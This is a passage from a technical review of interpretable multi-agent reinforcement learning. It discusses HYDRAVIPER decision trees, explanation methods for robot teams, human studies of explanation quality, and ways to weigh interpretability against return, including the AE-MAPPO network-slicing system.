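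Growing the trees together is slow. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, introduced HYDRAVIPER, which moves the coordination into the choice of training examples. It averages the expert values of all the agents in a team and compares the experts' joint action with the worst joint action:

$$w(x) = \bar V^*(x) - \min_{a_1,\dots,a_n} \bar Q^*(x, a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

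The corridor situation now has its full weight of 8, because in the worst case neither robot slows down. The algorithm fits each tree separately to the same weighted sample, which is fast.

HYDRAVIPER makes two other changes that save simulation time. VIPER and its successors collect the same number of episodes in every round, even early ones when the trees are still poor. HYDRAVIPER discards examples in which the choice of action hardly matters, then collects only enough new episodes to replace them. This leaves more of the simulation budget for later rounds, when the trees behave more like the final ones.

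The other change concerns the final selection. After 100 rounds there are 100 candidate teams, and testing them all equally wastes episodes on bad ones. HYDRAVIPER treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. It tests each team a few times, then keeps testing the team with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_m + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln B}{n_m}},$$

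where $\hat\mu_m$ is team $m$'s average return so far, $n_m$ the number of tests it has had, $B$ the total budget and $c$ a constant. The second term favours teams with few tests, so one unlucky episode doesn't rule out a good team. With 5,000 test episodes, the published rule gives each team 18 tests and leaves 3,200 for the promising ones. With 1,000 episodes, the budget for the traffic tasks, the first round alone would need 1,400, so the code presumably uses a smaller minimum there.

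Chen and colleagues tested HYDRAVIPER on cooperative navigation, physical deception and two simulated traffic corridors based on real roads in Cologne and Ingolstadt. The agents control the lights at three intersections in Cologne during the morning rush hour and at seven intersections in Ingolstadt in the afternoon. All trees had a maximum depth of four, and each result is an average over ten runs. Lower scores are better in every environment except physical deception, where higher is better.

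| Task and measure | Neural expert | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | MAVIPER's running time | HYDRAVIPER's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 | 5.9 hours | 3 minutes |
| Physical deception, reward | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Cologne, queue length | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 | 10.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
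| Ingolstadt, queue length | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 hours | 3.1 hours |

All of these methods require an existing neural expert. HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER in the first two tasks and beat it in traffic, while taking 1% to 36% as long. HYDRAVIPER also did almost as well with a tenth to a fifth of the episodes. Growing the trees jointly didn't help MAVIPER with traffic lights, where its queues were no shorter than IVIPER's.

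The trees did clearly worse than the neural experts only in cooperative navigation, where their penalty was 18% higher. In physical deception and Cologne, the confidence intervals overlap. In Ingolstadt, the trees' queues were 14% shorter than the expert's, which is surprising for a method that learns by imitation. However, HYDRAVIPER selects the best of 100 teams by task performance, and the paper describes no such selection for the expert. The result shows that this expert could be improved, and a better neural policy might outperform the trees.

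Copying the expert's actions without any of these corrections fails badly. The preprint of *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* reports that plain imitation trees had an average queue of 169 in Ingolstadt, more than seven times the expert's.

The weights become slow to calculate as the team grows, because the algorithm has to check every joint action. Ingolstadt's seven intersections have 1,944 joint actions. Dividing the intersections into two groups reduced this to 72 for the larger group and cut the running time by up to 47%, while queues stayed similar. Chen and colleagues believe that seven was the largest coordinated team yet for an interpretable method, but they note that another study used neural policies to control 2,510 traffic lights.

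### Is a tree of the necessary depth still readable?

Depth is a convenient measure of readability because it is easy to count, and Milani and colleagues capped it at six because small trees are considered interpretable. HYDRAVIPER worked best at depth four in all four tasks. Trees of depth two and three did worse in cooperative navigation because agents there have to consider several targets and teammates. Trees of depth five also did marginally worse, although they can reproduce any tree of depth four. The researchers suspect they had too little data to coordinate the larger trees. The 18% loss in cooperative navigation is therefore specific to these algorithms, and a better one might find trees of the same depth that lose less.

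One of the Ingolstadt trees, of depth four, has ten tests and chooses among three signal phases. Each test compares the number of vehicles waiting to make a particular movement with a threshold. The first test checks the queue on a side street. If the queue is short, the tree mostly serves the main road, and if it is long, the tree gives time to traffic turning out of the side street. A traffic engineer could follow these rules and object to a threshold.

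A decision tree's depth does not show whether a reader can understand what its tests refer to. Qian and colleagues' tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man uses 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In one decision, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can follow all three tests and still not know whether the agent is chasing a pellet or avoiding a ghost.

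Reading the trees one by one shows what each agent does in a given situation, but not how the agents' actions combine. Three trees of depth four can have 45 tests between them, which is still manageable, but each tree has up to 16 leaves, so there are up to 4,096 combinations of leaves. With seven agents, there are up to about 268 million. To find out whether two defenders will ever leave a target open, an engineer would need simulations or a formal check like the one for Pong.

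No one has tested either team method with human readers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't show whether the trees help people understand the policies. The existing studies with people use single agents. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people traced decisions through a tree, a list of rules and a small neural network for balancing a pole. Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that shallow trees are easier to understand. In *ReShap*, 50 people traced decisions through the Ms. Pac-Man tree. These tasks measure whether people can follow the tests in a tree.

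A larger study, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), reports that 231 participants predicted an agent's actions better with a tree than with either of two text explanations, but rated one of the texts as more useful than the tree. If a team's operators chose their own form of explanation, they might not choose the one that helps them most.

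### Trees and programs written by language models

Language models can now write readable policies without a neural expert to copy. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes Co-π-tree, a method in which a language model writes two connected trees for a cooking game. One predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose an action. After the program plays with a partner, the language model reads a record of the game and revises the branch that seems to have caused trouble. The new version replaces the old one if it scores at least as well.

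Co-π-tree scored higher with unfamiliar partners than every neural and language-model baseline in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and role. In one kitchen with narrow passages, it scored 118, compared with 85 for the best neural policy. It did worst in a kitchen where the players depend on each other most because they must pass items across a counter. In one of the two roles there, it scored 36 and the best neural policy scored 61. These comparisons measure how well a policy adapts to unfamiliar partners, so they don't show how Co-π-tree would compare with a neural team that had trained together. Co-π-tree chooses only high-level actions such as "pick up an onion", and a separate program finds the route, which keeps the trees short.

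The tree that predicts the partner makes the policy appear to take the partner into account, but it doesn't always improve performance. With artificial partners, a variant whose action tree ignored the prediction scored higher than the full version in six of the ten combinations. With human partners, the full version had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, though the researchers compared it only with its own variants. They measured the humans' reward but not whether the humans understood the trees.

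Other systems write general programs. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) cites rule-based code that won nearly all its StarCraft battles. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes one such system, LLM-SMAC, which writes a single central decision tree that uses global information. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) also gives all agents one shared Python program with access to the full state. With a central program, no agent has to guess what the others can see, which is the difficulty that MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER address. Its win rates are therefore weak evidence of how well separate trees with partial information would perform. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) searches over the code of the planner and scheduler that direct a group of moving agents.

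Readable code can also help the agents themselves. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), agents play a version of the foraging game used to test ELV, and they read one another's programs and adapt to them. A neural policy's weights would be of little use to a teammate trying to adapt.

Programs like these can be readable and still mislead. *RELIC* (2026) prints the complete programs of five teams and finds redundant branches and constants that suit only one problem. It warns that a plausible-looking expression may do nothing useful. An engineer can check whether a branch matters by deleting it and measuring the team's return again. This is easier with a program than with a neural network because each branch is a separate piece of text.

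## Explaining a policy after training, and testing whether people understand it

Post-hoc explanations do not change a team's neural policies, so they do not affect its return. A regulariser or decision tree that lowers return is therefore worth using only if it helps people more than a description of the ordinary policy would. Testing this requires experiments with people, which few researchers who explain trained teams have run.

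In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) generated two kinds of explanation, a summary of what the team does and answers to questions about it, and tested both on volunteers.

### Summarising an episode without a shared clock

The method treats the policies as black boxes. It runs an episode and uses the rewards and changes of state to work out which tasks each agent completed, and in what order. The agents have no common clock, so it isn't always possible to tell whether one agent's task came before another's. But agents that complete a task together must all have been there at the same moment.

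Suppose robot 1 fights a fire and robot 2 checks the stairs. The two robots then remove an obstacle together, and robot 2 rescues a victim. The summary is a graph with arrows from the fire to the obstacle, from the stairs to the obstacle, and from the obstacle to the victim. It shows that the fire came before the rescue, although no robot did both. It doesn't specify whether the fire or the stairs came first.

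The algorithm builds this graph, known as a Hasse diagram, by going through the agents one at a time. It adds a node for each new task, records which agents took part, and draws an arrow from the agent's previous task. At the end it deletes every arrow that the others already imply. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram preserves each agent's own sequence of tasks.

Each diagram covers one episode and is small. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, a diagram has eight nodes, one for each task and one for the start. The baseline, which draws a separate graph for each agent, needs 534 nodes but covers 100 episodes. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so showing them all would take 800 nodes. The researchers suggest showing only the most frequent diagram, which here would represent 1% of the episodes.

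### Answering "When", "Why not" and "What"

A user might ask, "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" The method answers in five steps:

1. Simulate many episodes and draw a diagram of each.
2. Mark the nodes where agents 2 and 4 complete task C as targets, and the rest as non-targets.
3. Describe every node by yes-or-no features, such as whether task A is complete. If a diagram doesn't settle whether a task came before C, count it as complete but flag it as uncertain.
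4. Find the shortest logical formula that separates targets from non-targets, using a standard method called the Quine–McCluskey algorithm.
5. Turn the formula into sentences, with "must" for certain features and "may" for uncertain ones.

The answer might be that task A must be complete and task B may need to be. For a "Why not" question, the user describes a situation in which the agents don't do the task, and the algorithm looks for the conditions that separate that situation from the successful cases. For a "What" question, the algorithm lists the tasks that come directly after the one in question, then adds those whose order is unclear.

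Boggess and colleagues tried this on search and rescue, level-based foraging, a robot warehouse, and a maze where some agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open for others. They trained the teams with SEAC, in which agents share experience during training, and with IA2C, in which each agent learns independently. IA2C didn't converge in the largest foraging and warehouse tasks, so they used smaller ones for it. Every explanation took less than a second to generate. These are the lengths of the "When" answers for the SEAC teams:

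| Domain | Agents | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Baseline conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The warehouse answer is shorter than the baseline's, but nobody could use a list of 153 things that may be necessary.

Also, "must" means only that the condition held whenever the agents did the task in the simulated episodes. The rules of the environment may require the robots to fight the fire before they clear the obstacle, or the robots may have just learned to do it in that order. An operator who wants to change the order needs to know which is true, but the explanation is worded the same way in both cases.

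### What the volunteers got right

Twenty people took part in the study of summaries. They saw the content of the diagrams as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules, so the study didn't test the diagrams themselves. Each person answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another, six with these summaries and six with the baseline graphs. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the summaries and 3.1 with the baseline.

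Participants also rated both kinds of summary on seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness. Only completeness was rated significantly higher for the new summaries (p ≈ 0.04), and that difference wouldn't remain significant after correcting for seven comparisons. Participants gave these ratings after learning how many questions they had got right.

The study of question answering had 21 participants. They scored more than two standard deviations higher with the new explanations on all three types of question, and rated those explanations higher on all seven qualities. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. In the paper's example of a "What" question, participants had to tick every task that could come next, and the new explanation listed exactly those tasks. The baseline never lists uncertain tasks, so its readers would have had to guess them.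 The "Why not" questions were a better test, because participants read an explanation of a failure on one map and then predicted what would happen on another.

An earlier study by the same group, *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023), had more participants and a more striking result. It presented a program that explains why a team can't carry out a plan that a user proposes, such as clearing the obstacle before fighting the fire. The program checks the plan against a model of the team's behaviour. If the plan fails, the program explains the first fault, repairs it and checks again until it has found every fault. The baseline explained only the first fault.

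The 88 participants read an explanation of why one plan would fail, then judged whether another would work. They could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". With the full explanations they got 3.1 of 4 right, and with the baseline only 0.6. Guessing at random between "yes" and "no" would average 2. Some participants may have chosen "not sure", but the baseline probably misled others into expecting a plan to work because it avoided the only fault they knew about.

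Their ratings hardly reflected this. The full explanations scored slightly higher on average, but the difference in completeness ratings wasn't significant. The researchers point out that participants didn't know how many faults there were, so they couldn't tell that the baseline had left some out.

### Why the measures disagree

Ratings, predictions and fidelity scores measure different things, and each can be high for the wrong reason.

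| Measure | How researchers obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Remove parts of the policy's input and see whether its output changes | People may be unable to use a faithful explanation |
| Understanding | Ask people to predict what the agents will do | The explanation may contain the answer |
| Satisfaction | Ask people to rate the explanation | People can't see what it leaves out |
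| Team performance | Have people work with the agents | The team may do well without using the explanation |

Boggess and colleagues' summaries describe the team's behaviour rather than the messages or features that drive it, so they have no fidelity score like those used for the graph explainers. They can still help someone predict what the team will do.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that people's satisfaction with explanations correlated only weakly with their test results. They were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), however, participants who received explanations were both more satisfied and better at diagnosing what had gone wrong for a single agent. In three scenarios, 27%, 86% and 62% of them got it right, compared with 3%, 33% and 27% of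 those without explanations.

That experiment follows Gyevnar and Towers' recommendation that every study include a group that gets no explanation. The three studies by Boggess and colleagues had no such group, so they show that one explanation is better than another, but not how much either adds to simply watching the robots.

Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking people what an agent's next sub-goal is, or what would have to change for it to act differently. The explanation mustn't give away the answer, as it does with the "What" questions. When people work alongside the agents, researchers can record the score, the time the team takes, and how often its members block one another or attempt the same job.

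### When people work with the agents

The first large experiments of this kind gave opposite results for different people. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had people build a house in Minecraft with an artificial helper. The helper followed the same hand-written decision trees throughout, but displayed either nothing, a short status message or the trees. In a preliminary study, 48 people watched such a team and answered questions about it. Both displays helped them understand the helper's decisions, and the trees also helped them predict its next moves.

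Thirty other people then built the house. The 13 slower builders, whom the researchers call novices, finished sooner with the status messages than with no explanation, but not with the trees. The 17 faster builders took longer with explanations, presumably because reading them was distracting. Participants overall still rated the helper with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one that gave no explanations.

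Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a benefit from explaining an ordinary neural policy in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*. They paired people with agents in Overcooked-AI, the cooking game that Co-π-tree plays. A separate network learned to predict the agent's next few actions from recordings of its games, without needing access to its policy, and the screen showed these predictions as arrows. The researchers found that, across five kitchens and two types of agent, teams performed better with the arrows and people were more aware of what the agent intended.

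Two other experiments in the same game found no such gain. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, assigned 50 people to five groups of ten. One group could see the agent's decision tree between games, while another played with the same agent but never saw its tree. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly. A third group could edit the tree. It did better than the group that could only look at the tree in the larger of the two kitchens, but not significantly better in the other.

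The group with a neural policy did best in the smaller kitchen, and in the larger one it beat every group except the one that could edit. This is weak evidence about whether readable policies make worse teammates in general, because these trees were already weaker after training. With their training partners, they scored 315 and 171 in the two kitchens, while the neural policies scored 403 and 295. The researchers had also trained the neural policies with a more varied set of partners. After pruning, the trees had only two and three leaves, so there wasn't much to learn from reading them.

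Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used an agent in which one network picks a human-readable subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another carries it out. The agent announced its subtasks in text to 14 people and aloud to 10, and said nothing to another 14. The groups with announcements averaged 114 points and the silent group 125. The difference isn't significant, and its 95% interval runs from about 25 points worse with announcements to 4 points better.

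People who received announcements seemed to improve faster, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6 for the others, though the difference wasn't significant either. They may just have been catching up. If scores rose in a straight line over the four games, they started about 18 points behind the others and finished about 4 behind.

The spoken announcements also weakened the bond that people felt with the agent, from 4.65 to 3.23 on a seven-point scale. The agent chose its subtask again at every time step, so it could announce one subtask and then do another, which one participant complained about. Each announcement accurately reported the policy's choice at that moment, but people took it as a promise about what the agent would do next.

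People may not like an agent even if it scores well. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that in the card game Hanabi, the team's score only weakly predicted how people felt about their AI partner.

### Explain afterwards, or build it in?

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for explaining trained policies without redesigning them, mainly because many trained teams already exist and their owners can't easily change the architecture. Methods that work directly on a trained network can also scale with it, whereas interpretable designs are hard to scale to many agents and, they argue, often reduce performance. Some direct methods can also change an agent's behaviour. Activation steering, for example, alters a network's internal signals to make an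 agent favour a different goal.

Their position paper contains no experiments. The claim about performance is too strong for decision trees, at least in small teams, since HYDRAVIPER's trees did clearly worse than their neural experts in only one of four tasks. The argument from scale is harder to answer because HYDRAVIPER's largest team in those tasks had seven agents.

The main objection to explaining a policy after training is that the explanation is only an approximation, and people may act on it where it is wrong. Poupart and colleagues accept much of this. They warn of "interpretability illusions" and note that there is usually no known right answer to check an explanation against.

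Even a proof may not be enough. In a 2023 paper, Boggess and colleagues offer a proof that whenever their program accepts a plan, the team can carry it out. But the program's model records which tasks each robot has completed, not the order. Suppose that in one episode the robots fight the fire, clear the obstacle and stop, and in another they clear the obstacle, fight the fire and rescue the victim. If the same robots do each of the two shared tasks in both episodes, the model treats the point after those tasks as the same state. The program would then accept "fire, obstacle, victim", even if the robots never rescue anyone after starting with the fire.

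A decision tree can't misrepresent the policy in this way, because the tree itself chooses the action. A built-in explanation can also let people control the agent. Correcting a concept can change what the agent does, as the oracle corrections did in the tag game, while correcting a summary does not. But the cooking agent's announcements also came from inside its policy, and they still led people to expect actions it didn't take.

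None of these experiments compares the two options directly. The 2024 study by Paleja and colleagues came closest, but its neural policy had no explanation. The study could have included another group that played with that policy while seeing arrows like those Wang and colleagues used. If that group had outscored the people who could edit their trees, there would have been little reason to accept the trees' lower return.

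## How to weigh interpretability against return

Suppose a designer has trained several versions of a team and measured the return and explanation quality of each. Unless one version is best on both measures, the designer needs a way to choose. One option is to pick the version with the highest weighted sum of the two measures, where the weight sets how much return a unit of explanation quality is worth. Another is to set a return floor and pick the version with the best explanations among those that meet it. The designer can also plot the Pareto front, which leaves out any version that another beats on one measure and at least equals on the other, and let a person choose from it.

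### A policy that no weight selects

Here are three hypothetical policies, with explanation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is return plus $w$ times quality.

| Policy | Return | Quality | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 4 | Score at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 11 |
| Clear | 6 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 16 |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, but no weight $w$ on explanation quality selects the middle one. It beats the opaque policy only if $0.4w$ exceeds 3, so $w$ must be above 7.5, and it beats the clear policy only if $0.6w$ is less than 1, so $w$ must be below about 1.7. As $w$ rises past 4, the choice switches from the opaque policy to the clear one. Requiring a return of at least 7 excludes the clear policy, and the middle policy then wins because it has better explanations than the opaque one.

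The weighted sum fails here because the middle policy lies below the straight line between the other two. At a quality of 0.4, that line is at a return of 8.4. A team could reach that point by playing the opaque policy in 60% of episodes and the clear one in the rest. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a general proof that if every objective is a discounted sum of rewards, the achievable combinations form a convex set, so a policy below the line between two others is never the best available trade-off.

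That result is little help when one of the objectives is explanation quality. The depth of a decision tree is a property of the whole policy and doesn't accumulate step by step like a reward. Two networks can also choose identical actions with different attention weights. An operator who needs to understand the team is unlikely to accept one that is opaque in 60% of episodes and earns only 6 in the others. Even if the operator did, no weight would pick out only that mixture, because at $w = 4$ every mixture of the two policies has the same score.

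*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) shows how much a weighted sum can miss in practice. In its test, a submarine looks for treasure, with more valuable treasure further away and a penalty of 1 for every step. Ten solutions are Pareto-optimal, but most lie in a dent like the one above. With 11 different weights, the weighted sum found only two solutions, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of good options for each state, found nine. However, it stores values for every combination of state and action, and it couldn't handle the larger of the study's two environments.

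Shah and Jeewa also tried Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises a policy's largest weighted shortfall from the best value on each measure. In the three-policy example, it would select the middle policy if a unit of quality had between 3 and 6.7 times the weight of a unit of return. In the submarine task, Chebyshev scalarisation found only three of the ten solutions, and in the larger environment it found fewer than the weighted sum.

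A weighted sum is still reasonable when the designer knows how much return they would give up for a more interpretable policy. *BASIL* (2025) searches for policies made of readable rules and scores each one by its average return minus $\lambda$ times the number of conditions in its rules. With $\lambda = 2$, removing five conditions makes up for losing 10 units of average return, and a designer can judge whether that trade is acceptable. Deciding how much return a unit of attention entropy should be worth is much harder.

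### Putting a floor under return

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, set a minimum return for a robot that works near a person. Among the behaviors that meet this minimum, the robot chooses the one the person would most expect. Predictability isn't the same as explanation quality, but its trade-off with return has the same structure. Hanni et al. object to earlier methods that added plan cost and predictability, because the two have different scales and a badly chosen weight could make the robot behave predictably but dangerously.

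Hanni and colleagues set the floor at a fraction $\delta$ of the best possible return, and a robot's return has to be at least that high from every state. In one example, the robot walks past a cliff. The quickest route, along the edge, earns 94, and the longest safe detour earns 90. A fall would earn far less, so they suggest setting $\delta$ to 90/94, or about 0.957, which permits every safe detour but no falls.

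The choice of floor can change behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from its value. In a test with a real robot, the user expected it to put a napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water was in the way. With $\delta = 0.85$, the robot drove round the vase and put the napkin where she expected it. With $\delta = 0.80$, it moved the vase first. A user worried about spills might prefer the higher floor.

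Setting the floor as a fraction of the expert's return also makes no sense when returns are negative. HYDRAVIPER's neural expert in cooperative navigation had an average penalty of 122.7, or a return of −122.7. A floor at 95% of that would be −116.6, which is better than the expert's own return. For such tasks, the designer can state the acceptable loss in units of return or in something more concrete, such as collisions.

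A floor is also easier to apply to finished policies than to enforce during training. A common way to enforce it is to raise the weight on explanations while return is above the floor and lower it when return drops below. This still optimises a weighted sum at any given moment, so in the three-policy example it could swing between the opaque and clear policies without settling on the middle one. Saving policies throughout training may help, since Shah and Jeewa's weighted-sum learner found some good solutions during training and then lost them.

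### Letting a person choose from the front

A front shows how much improving either return or explanation quality reduces the other. In the three-policy example, someone who had set a return floor of 7 would see that giving up one more unit of return raises explanation quality from 0.4 to 1, and might then prefer a floor of 6. But a designer who can move the floor after seeing the results can justify almost any policy, so it is better to commit to a floor beforehand and publish the whole front with it.

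The shape of the front affects how many policies are worth training. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) distinguishes cases where the best policies cluster together, cases where mixtures of two extreme policies cover the whole front, and cases that need extra policies in between. A designer has to try a few weights to find out which case applies.

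Scores for return and interpretability may not be enough to choose between policies. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) warn in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that policies with similar returns can behave very differently, and that a small change in the weights can produce a drastically different policy. They propose tools that show these differences so a person can inspect the policies before choosing. In a team of robots, for example, two policies with the same return might differ in which robot always gives way.

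A front can also contain too many options. In a cave game, Hanni and colleagues' method returned 25 candidate policies with a floor of 93% and 197 with a floor of 90%. They narrowed these down by also scoring the policies on the average distance the agent kept from a monster.

A designer can produce decision trees with different balances of interpretability and return without training each one from scratch. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with a large tree and simplify it in small steps. After each candidate edit, they run the policy again and measure its return and several proxies for interpretability, so they can see which cuts were harmless. They worked with single agents, and in a team every edit would have to be tested with all the other agents' trees running.

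### AE-MAPPO and the mobile network

*Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing* (Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues, 2026) applies a weighted sum to a team of agents. Its system, AE-MAPPO, divides a simulated mobile network among three services: urgent traffic such as industrial control, mobile broadband, and large numbers of simple devices. An agent for each service allocates its power, bandwidth and computing capacity. The policy puts attention weights on features of the network's state, such as queue length, and the system shows operators these weights as the explanation.

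The explainability score has three terms,

$$\mathcal{E} = 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{sparse}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{cons}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{faith}} .$$

Sparsity is $1 - H(\alpha)/\ln d$, where $H(\alpha)$ is the attention entropy and $d$ is the number of features. It is 0 when attention is spread evenly and 1 when all of it is on one feature. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the attention weights in similar states. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attention weights and the size of $\partial U/\partial s$, which measures how strongly each feature affects $U$, the services' total utility.

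A policy could score fairly well on this measure without explaining much. If it put all its attention on the same feature in every state, its sparsity and consistency would both be 1, for a total of 0.6 even with zero faithfulness. The faithfulness term also rewards attention to features that affect how well the network performs, but a faithful explanation would identify features that affect what the agent does. These can differ, since a policy might attend to an important queue but barely change its actions in response.

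Fatehi and colleagues report these percentages. SHAP and LIME are post-hoc explainers that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision.

| System | Performance | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box deep reinforcement learning | 100 | 0 |
| AE-MAPPO | 94.2 | 89 |
| Plain MAPPO | 93 | 15 |
| Attention-based reinforcement learning | 88 | 68 |
| With SHAP | 82 | 45 |
| With LIME | 79 | 52 |

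AE-MAPPO scored slightly higher than plain MAPPO on overall performance and far higher on explainability. Its separate latency score was slightly lower, at 92% against MAPPO's 95%. Fatehi and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between performance and explainability comes from the choice of architecture and isn't fundamental.

The AE-MAPPO paper has too little evidence to show how the weight on explainability affects return. It describes the balance as tunable, but gives no value for the weight and reports no results with different weights. Its plot of a "Pareto frontier" has one point for each system, so it compares designs and doesn't show how AE-MAPPO performs as the weight increases. Comparing AE-MAPPO with plain MAPPO doesn't isolate the effect of the weight either, because AE-MAPPO also adds six attention mechanisms and a three-phase allocation strategy. The missing control is AE-MAPPO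 with the weight set to zero.

They also don't explain how they calculated the percentages. MAPPO's 15% can't have come directly from the formula for $\mathcal{E}$, which needs attention weights that plain MAPPO doesn't have.

Taken at face value, the table still shows a trade-off. The black-box system scores 5.8 points higher on performance than AE-MAPPO, which Fatehi and colleagues attribute to rare cases where the attention mechanisms rule out unusual allocations. Both systems are on the Pareto front, so the choice between them depends on the minimum scores required. Fatehi and colleagues call for performance above 90% and explainability above 85%, which only AE-MAPPO achieves. They base these thresholds on operator surveys and regulatory guidelines but don't cite any. A performance floor of 95% would exclude AE-MAPPO and favor the black-box system.

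The low performance of the post-hoc methods is odd, because explaining a finished policy doesn't change its actions. Fatehi and colleagues say that SHAP's repeated queries take too long for a network that has to react within 10 milliseconds. But SHAP could run after the network acts, so the black-box system would keep its 100% performance.

### When explainability is part of the reward

AE-MAPPO's reward at each step is the services' utility plus a weight times the explainability $\mathcal{E}$, so its return no longer measures how well the network runs. Suppose the weight is 10, and one policy has a utility of 100 and an explainability of 0.2, while another has a utility of 96 and an explainability of 0.8. Their rewards are 102 and 104. If training moved from the first policy to the second, the training curve would rise while the service got worse. The curve also can't be meaningfully compared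 with that of plain MAPPO, whose reward doesn't include explainability. Researchers who use such a reward need to report utility separately.

Combined scores can hide the same problem. Fatehi and colleagues also summarise each system by the area it covers on a chart of six measures, where AE-MAPPO gets 86% and MAPPO 64%. MAPPO's lack of explanations counts against it on two of the six, explainability and autonomy. Its autonomy score is low because, they argue, operators have to check unexplained decisions.

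Putting an explainability term in the reward can also change what the agents do. The attention weights depend on the state, not on the action that follows, so an agent's immediate bonus is the same whichever action it takes. An action can only affect later bonuses, by leading to states where attention is more focused or more consistent. The reward term thus encourages agents to steer the network towards situations that are easy to explain, but does little to make their attention clearer in the situations they already face. AE-MAPPO has a second explainability term in its training loss, which can do that directly. A designer who only wants clearer explanations should put the term only in the loss.

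### Trade-off plots from single agents

The most systematic measurements of the trade-off come from studies of single agents. Kohler and colleagues trained roughly 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural experts on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests use weighted sums of several features) and neural networks with at most 16 units in each of two layers.

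They used two measures of interpretability that don't need human readers. The time a computer takes to choose one action stands in for the effort of working the action out by hand, and the size of the policy in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as a plain Python program with each arithmetic step written out. Without this rewriting, a large tree and a small one got almost the same score, because software libraries hide the arithmetic behind a single command.

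For each task, they took the best-performing policy of each type, ran it for 100 new episodes, and plotted its return against both measures. A small neural network gave the best balance in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and a tree did in Pong. Simpler policies didn't always earn less, and in LunarLander return stayed high until the policies became very simple. None of the simple policies could solve Seaquest, a game with 180 numbers in each observation. The number of features in the observation was the best predictor of how interpretable a good policy could be.

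Qian and colleagues also found that the results depended on the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a tree copied from a PPO policy kept almost all of the policy's return, and logistic regression (a weighted formula for each action) kept 74%. In LunarLander, the tree kept 82% and logistic regression kept 99%.

Kohler and colleagues also write that Pong requires a minimum level of interpretability, but their result shows this only for the small copies of their neural expert. They set the target score no higher than what the expert had achieved, so a large network can evidently solve the game.

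Like tree depth, these measures don't show whether a reader can understand the features a policy uses or predict what several agents will do together. The plots are still a good template for research on teams of agents, where nobody has published anything comparable for a range of policy types.

### A procedure for choosing λ

The following steps are for a team trained with an interpretability penalty, but most also apply to choosing the depth of a tree or the number of concepts.

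1. **Fix the purpose of the explanation.** Fidelity is a suitable measure for an engineer looking for faults, and a test of prediction suits a person working beside the robots.

2. **Set the acceptable loss before training.** Choose a separate limit for each task measure that matters, such as success, collisions and time.

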